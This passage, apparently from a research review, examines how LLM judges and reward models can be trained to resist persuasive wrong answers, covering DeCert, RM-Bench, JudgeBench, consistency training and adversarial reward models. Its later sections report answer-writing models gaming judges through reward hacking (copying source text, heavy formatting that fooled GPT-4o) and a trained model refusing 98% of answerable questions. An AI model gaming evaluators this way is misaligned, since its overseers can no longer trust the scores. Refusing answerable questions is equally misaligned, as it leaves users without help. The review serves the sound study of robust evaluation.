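| Model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
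| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 73.5 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 39.8 | 64.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, DeCert | 76.2 | 52.0 | 51.3 | 43.9 | 64.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdict only | 63.3 | 39.1 | 37.0 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeCert | 67.0 | 42.6 | 45.5 | 40.8 | 51.8 | 23.8 |

On JudgeBench, Qwen made 13 more correct choices out of 350 overall, and Llama made 12 more. Chance could explain a good part of these gains, although both models improved on both benchmarks. Llama did slightly worse on reasoning, with two fewer correct choices, and on maths, with one fewer. Its gain came almost entirely from knowledge questions, which would be surprising if DeCert had mainly taught it to follow arguments more closely.

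DeCert also has more to train on, because verdict-only training can't use questions where every verdict was right. But the extra pairs alone probably don't explain the gain. When Sun and colleagues combined the three scores with an ordinary average instead of the cube root, Llama chose correctly in both answer orders on 43.0% of RM-Bench comparisons, compared with 46.7% without any pairs that compare reasons for the same verdict and 52.9% with DeCert. The choice of pairs evidently matters too, and a seemingly small change to the formula can undo the benefit.

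The judges also became less sensitive to the order of the answers, although DeCert never trained them on swapped orders. On HelpSteer3, the share of comparisons that Llama judged correctly in both orders rose by 14.8 points, to 60.0%, and Qwen's rose by 9.3 points, to 62.9%. These gains are relative to the untrained models, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary training on verdicts. The RM-Bench rise from 46.7% to 52.9% is better evidence that comparing reasons helps, because the baseline there was trained only on verdicts.

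Sun and colleagues also tested whether the reasons depended on the answers' content. They edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue changed, for instance by introducing or removing an error. Llama's reasons reflected the change 88.9% of the time with DeCert, up from 64.5%. This is encouraging for judges that have to find a flaw in a fluent explanation, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that good reasons may not show how the model reached its verdict.

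### What RM-Bench and JudgeBench test

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,327 pairs of better and worse responses covering chat, safety, maths and code. In chat, the worse response contains a deliberate factual error, which may be a single word. In one pair, the better response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the worse one says it illustrates quantum entanglement. In maths and code, both responses are GPT-4o's attempts, one right and one wrong.

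Each response has a concise version, a detailed version and a detailed version with formatting, so each pair yields nine comparisons. A third of these form the hard set, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. One reward model that Liu and colleagues tested gave the correct response about the cat 4.48 points, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

The hard set comes closest to testing resistance to a persuasive wrong answer, but the main results for RationaleRM and DeCert include only the average across all comparisons. That average can hide a serious weakness on the hard set, where the best reward model in Liu and colleagues' study scored 46.6%, worse than guessing, despite averaging 70.1% overall. A two- or three-point gain in the average could come from resisting elaborate style, from spotting more errors when the styles match, or from the safety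 questions, where the choice is often between refusing a harmful request and answering it.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs right and wrong answers from the same model, GPT-4o, to keep their style as similar as possible. The researchers sampled several answers to difficult questions and kept the questions where GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers. The 350 pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and coding (42). The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a failure, so a judge that guessed independently each time would score about 25%.

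A judge's score on JudgeBench depends heavily on whether it can solve the problems itself. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% and judged 64.3% correctly. A higher score may therefore mean that training improved the judge's knowledge or reasoning. For DeCert, it may also mean that the verdict depends less on the order of the two answers, since a judge that stops changing its verdict when they are swapped gains on JudgeBench even if its accuracy in a single order stays the same.

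Both benchmarks make the judge choose between a better and a worse answer, so it can't improve its score just by becoming stricter about everything, as some judges did in JUPE. But neither benchmark keeps a wrong answer fixed while making its explanation more persuasive. The judges trained on their reasons may well resist such explanations better, because they cite more evidence and fewer generalities. To find out, someone would have to give them the same pairs with and without a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, and count how many right choices become wrong when the argument is added.

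### Whether judges need human reasons to learn from

Wang and colleagues think that training judges will require reasons written by humans for the foreseeable future. Even the strongest models they tested recovered only about 40% of the points that human experts made, so reasons written by a model may teach a judge to look for the wrong things. They add that asking annotators to explain their choices is already good practice because it makes them more careful, and that the only extra work is arranging the explanations into separate points.

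However, a low match doesn't prove that a model's reasons are bad, because several sound arguments can support the same choice. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this but expect it to matter little in practice, since strong models' reasons usually agree with the reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro's reasons disagreed with the references in only 5.6% of its correct verdicts, but this is weak support because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the references and graded the matches. GPT-5 with extended reasoning is a fairer example, and its reasons disagreed in 11.7% of its correct verdicts.

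Sun and colleagues object to any use of references, because valid reasons may not resemble the reference and reasons that do resemble it may rest on a false claim. DeCert supports their view, since it raised Llama's agreement with human reasons from 20.6% to 26.2% without training on any human reasons. In their tests, DeCert also beat R-Align's 8-billion-parameter judge, by 76.2% to 72.8% on RM-Bench and 52.0% to 48.6% on JudgeBench. But their verdict-only version of the same base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 73.5% and 48.3%, roughly level with R-Align. The two methods also used different data and training procedures, so the comparison can't show whether references help.

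DeCert's own checks are unreliable. Sun and colleagues compared the issues GPT-4o mini listed with those people identified in 500 examples. GPT-4o mini found 29.3% of the human-identified issues, and the larger GPT-4o found 29.9%. Some of the unmatched issues may still be valid, but the figures fit Wang and colleagues' point that models and people identify different things. The combined score worked better on deliberately damaged reasons. It dropped for 89.5% of those with fabricated evidence and 67.4% of those with important issues removed, but it also dropped for about a fifth of those where the only change was the addition of true but irrelevant details.

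The source of the reasons could matter more for persuasive wrong answers than these benchmarks suggest. In DeCert, the models that check soundness and list the issues also read the candidates' explanations. A fluent but wrong explanation might mislead them into marking a judge's correct objection as unsupported and ranking it below a vaguer reason for the same verdict. A human expert who has found the error can check the judge's reasons without relying on another model, although a good argument can mislead people too. Nobody has yet compared human and model supervision on explanations written to mislead.

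## Whether trained resistance carries over and spares good explanations

A selector that resists the persuasive wrong answers in its test set after training may have learned to discount every explanation, including the good ones. It may also resist only the kinds of wrong answer it trained on, or fail once another model learns to write answers that it prefers. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to these problems, but most of them trained the models that write answers or used judges without further training, so they provide little direct evidence about ranking losses.

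### How persuadable a judge should be

Judges should be open to persuasion by either side, but they shouldn't decide a case by which side had the better advocate. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how AI judges handle this tension. To get cases on which competent experts disagreed, they chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. Four language models of varying skill wrote arguments for each side. Twenty judge set-ups, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, then decided the cases after reading one argument per side.

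Each advocate argued for either side at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would favour each advocate about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the departure from half:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases the two advocates won, and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 contests out of 100, p is 0.25.

Every set-up was persuadable to some degree. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the more successful one won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The cases have no answer key, so nobody can say which of these figures is right. A judge that nearly always sides with the stronger advocate may be responding to better legal arguments or just to better prose. Some of the effect came from legal content. When an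 advocate model argued against itself, the version that had seen the arguments from the real case won more often in all eight match-ups, usually by a small margin.

A low score doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The table compares three judges with similar scores. The last two columns show how often each judge changed its verdict when the two sides swapped places, and how often a single argument overturned the verdict it had reached without seeing any arguments.

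| Judge | Persuadability | Changed when order reversed | Changed by one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 0.10 | 18% | 11% |
| Magistral Small | 0.11 | 38% | 86% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 0.09 | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano had the lowest persuadability, but its verdicts changed with the order of the arguments about as often as they would by chance. It probably looked resistant because it couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. Claude's independence depended on the format. It changed its verdict 55% of the time when the prompt included its own earlier decision followed by a user's argument for the other side.

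### Learning to ignore hints

When questions have known answers, researchers can count the good and bad effects of persuasion separately. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) does this for models that answer multiple-choice questions. A cue is a hint, such as "I believe the answer is B", that points to an option without giving evidence for it. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with or without the cue.

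Gupta and colleagues compared four versions of this training on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. All four used the same 1,213 questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, which was correct in 239 cases. BCT trains the model to repeat the answer it gave without the suggestion. ACT trains it to keep its internal activations the same as without the suggestion, and AttCT does this for its attention patterns. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer about as often as it would without the suggestion.

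All four made the models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence. The fairest comparison took questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Afterwards they followed both far less, and the drop for correct suggestions was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

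The training objective explains much of this, because a model that ignores every cue satisfies it perfectly. BCT's target was the model's own answer even when the suggestion was correct. Gemma's own answer differed from the correct suggestion on 144 of the 239 questions, so BCT trained it to disregard a correct hint on those questions.

Gupta and colleagues then used the correct answers to choose BCT's training targets. They kept the model's own answer when it was right, replaced it when it was wrong and the cue was right, and dropped the other questions. The training still didn't selectively reduce the influence of wrong cues. On Gemma, it reduced the influence of correct cues 1.06 times as much as that of wrong ones, and both reductions were smaller than with ordinary BCT. On Llama, it did not clearly reduce the influence of wrong cues.

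### What follows for ranking

Consistency training is a different method from ranking. A ranking loss penalizes a selector for ignoring explanations whenever reading them would help it tell a correct candidate from a wrong one. Explanations also contain steps that a model can check, unlike bare suggestions. Gupta and colleagues therefore give no direct reason to expect that ranking makes selectors ignore good explanations.

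Their result does show what can happen when indifference satisfies the training objective, and a ranking loss can come close to that situation. As with answer-only labels, a selector that can work out the answers itself doesn't need to read the explanations. If persuasive text always accompanies the wrong candidate, the selector can learn to mark down such text wherever it appears and so penalize fluent correct answers, as in the two-feature example.

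The closest evidence that ranking helps comes from preference optimisation, which commonly uses the same kind of loss as Con-J. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal in which training a model only to resist persuasion made it worse at accepting useful persuasion, while preference optimisation could teach it when to accept. They also cite a benchmark by Yang and Yeung on which supervised training with the same targets did not teach this. These studies suggest that models learn something from contrasting good and bad responses that they don't learn from imitation, but the models in them answered questions, so a selector might behave differently.

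Chung and colleagues' results with Jev can be used to estimate how much accuracy a judge would lose if training made it resist good and bad explanations alike. Explanations changed 7.0% of Jev's choices from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong. If training halved both effects, Jev would avoid 1.65 points of damage but lose 3.5 points of repair, and its accuracy would fall from 91.8% to about 90%. With the damage halved, Jev could lose at most 24% of the repairs before its accuracy fell. Ordinary candidates, which are written without the answer key, might repair fewer choices, so there might be less to lose. But on a test containing only misleading explanations, the training would look successful because it halved the damage, and the drop in accuracy would not show.

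### Unfamiliar kinds of misleading answer

Gupta and colleagues also tested the models on five types of cue not used in training: an earlier answer planted in the conversation, a distracting fact, an argument for a wrong option, and two kinds of misleading worked example. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each method reduced the share of Llama's correct answers that a wrong cue overturned.

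| Method | Cue type used in training | Five new cue types, average |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | 20.4 | 0.05 |
| ACT | 31.8 | 9.5 |
| AttCT | 28.0 | 7.3 |
| RMCT | 51.3 | 23.3 |

Every method did less than half as well on the new types, and BCT barely helped. The comparison is rough, because some cue types may have had more influence than others to begin with. The average also combines the argument for a wrong option, the most relevant type here, with four others that resemble persuasive explanations much less.

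Moving a familiar cue could undo the training too. Every training cue came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues put the same kind of cue at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of its influence on either model. Training BCT with cues in four positions made it work against cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama this halved its effect when the cue came first. A selector could have a similar problem if the explanation always came before the answer in its training data but after it in the finished system.

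The transfer may be weak partly because training left the underlying mechanism in place. In both models, a few attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) carry the influence of cues to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these heads in the trained models to the state they have when there is no cue. This corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors caused by cues, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

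Some of the apparent resistance to cues was spurious. After RMCT, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions that had no cue, and a model that favours D will look resistant to any hint that names another letter. Training Gemma on the same answers with no cues in the prompts also gave two thirds of BCT's benefit on the trained cue. A test of a ranking-trained selector needs a similar control, such as an equal amount of training on ordinary pairs, to show that the misleading pairs caused the improvement.

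Researchers have studied reward models more directly. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to find responses that a reward model scores highly even though they are poor and unlike the reward model's training data. It found such responses even for Nemotron 340B, a large reward model from NVIDIA. Adding these responses to the training data made reward models more robust, and answer-writing models later trained with those reward models exploited their mistakes less.

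*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) takes a related approach, steering text generation towards responses that the reward model misjudges. With a small share of these examples (5%) in training, the reward model withstood altered responses from outside its training data, with little loss of ordinary usefulness. The paper doesn't claim that this robustness is universal, and gives paraphrases in a different style as a possible exception. This matters for persuasive explanations because a distractor can keep the same faulty reasoning and change only the style.

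Neither method targets persuasion. A poor response that scores highly because it is unlike the reward model's training data may have little in common with a well-argued wrong solution. Xie and colleagues' reward model, trained with an ordinary ranking loss, did badly on pairs where the worse response was more elaborate. However, its training data did not deliberately include misleading pairs, so the result doesn't show how well training against a preference for elaborate text transfers.

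There still seems to be no direct test that trains a selector on pairs containing some kinds of persuasive wrong explanation and tests it on others. The techniques that Hwang and colleagues used would suit such a test well, because they derive from Aristotle's division of persuasion into appeals to logic, emotion and character. A researcher could train the selector on two of these families and test it on the third, attaching the same appeals to correct solutions too. If the selector rejected more wrong solutions in the untrained family without marking down the correct ones, that would be good evidence that the resistance carries over.

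### Answer-writers that learn what judges reward

A fixed set of distractors can't show what happens when a model adapts to the selector. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied this adaptation in document-based question answering, where a system retrieves text and a generator writes an answer from it. Judges without reference answers often assess such answers by whether the document supports them. A generator can easily pass by copying a sentence from the document, even if the sentence doesn't answer the question.

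Nagori trained generators by reinforcement learning on easily computed measures of an answer's wording, which stood in for the criteria that judges score. Some of these measures rewarded overlap between the answer and the document. On PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe biomedical questions, the trained generators averaged 0.21 accuracy, compared with 0.51 for the original model. Across 12 generators, those that copied more tended to be less accurate. The correlation was −0.74, though with so few generators the plausible range is about −0.3 to −0.9. A judge without reference answers would still rate the copied text as highly faithful to the document.

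The accuracy figure counts only answers that the generator states itself. With three possible answers, guessing would score about a third, so 0.21 suggests that many responses contained no answer of their own. Nagori found that accuracy fell when the generator copied text instead of giving an answer. When it answered first and then copied, the answer still counted and the copied text only added clutter. The generator also repeated the question inside tags, which did not reduce accuracy.

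A common fix, a capped penalty for bad formatting, made word-for-word copying worse. Nagori tested this penalty and another fix, cleaning, alone and together, repeating each combination with six matched random seeds. The copying rate rose to 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 with cleaning alone. A popular automatic measure of faithfulness can also miss the problem. It returned no score for 28 to 41% of the answers from generators that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7% of the original model's answers to the same questions, so its averages left out many of the affected answers.

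Nagori's generators trained only against easily computed substitutes for a judge's criteria, and a real judge might have penalised some of the copying. Copied text also isn't persuasion in the usual sense, since the sentences may all be true. But *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports much the same outcome from training on a faithfulness reward itself. A 9-billion-parameter model's reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 while the copied share of its text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%. The share of its answers that matched the reference fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Penalising copying also had a side effect there, as the model began refusing to answer, with refusals reaching 69.3% by three quarters of the way through training.

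Presentation can be enough to exploit a judge. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a training run in which a 4-billion-parameter model was rewarded according to GPT-4o's verdicts on its answers. At around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on a separate set of factual questions rose from about 5% to about 95%. It had learned to write with headings, bullet points, bold text and phrases like "Key context:". Only 6.7% of the responses marked correct contained the reference answer. That is about 6% of all responses, close to where the model had started. This was a single run, and the other models and reward mixtures in the same project behaved normally.

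*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* finds that stronger verifiers are much harder to exploit, though not immune. The rubric, the list of criteria that the verifier checks, can also omit qualities that matter, and a stronger verifier doesn't fix that. Verifiers using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original one. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

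The clearest counterexample is *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which used a typed decision model as the reward in maths training. Developers had calibrated the model's probabilities so that, for instance, about 70% of the answers it rated at 70% would be correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the answer-writer's true accuracy. This average could hide some overrated wrong answers if correct ones were underrated, but growing exploitation should have narrowed the gap, which did not happen. However, the run was short. In a different project, GPT-4o's verdicts also showed no sign of trouble until around step 400, although steps in the two projects aren't strictly comparable.

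### Keeping the selector in training

If a model keeps finding new weaknesses in the judge that selects its answers, the judge may need to keep learning too. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trained a judge alongside a model that wrote abstracts for medical research grants. The judge's training data included the model's earlier attempts so that it would keep recognizing old tricks. It stayed accurate on those attempts, but its accuracy on new ones repeatedly fell and recovered as the model changed. A test on only the old attempts would have missed these drops. The model's task was to make its abstracts pass for real ones, so the judge was not choosing between right and wrong answers.

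*RLAC* (2025) also trains both sides together. A critic picks out the most likely error in a text or program, and an outside check decides whether the error is real. Critics that kept changing worked better than fixed ones. Without the outside check, the critic and the writer could drift towards a shared mistake. OpenAI's prover-verifier game uses the answer key as its outside check, and its verifier became harder for separately trained attackers to fool.

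Continued training can also make a selector reject too many correct answers, and a model trained on its verdicts can then refuse questions it is able to answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used a judge to reward a model's answers to factual questions. When the judge accepted a wrong answer, the model learned that answer only for that question. But the judge also rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the trained model then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. When Yue and Vance blocked it from replying "I don't know", it got 94% of them right. Neither its overall accuracy nor its overall refusal rate revealed the problem.

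A selector that has learned to rate fluent explanations lower could have a similar effect if developers use it as a reward model. The answer-writer might stop explaining correct answers clearly, or stop answering questions that need clear explanations.
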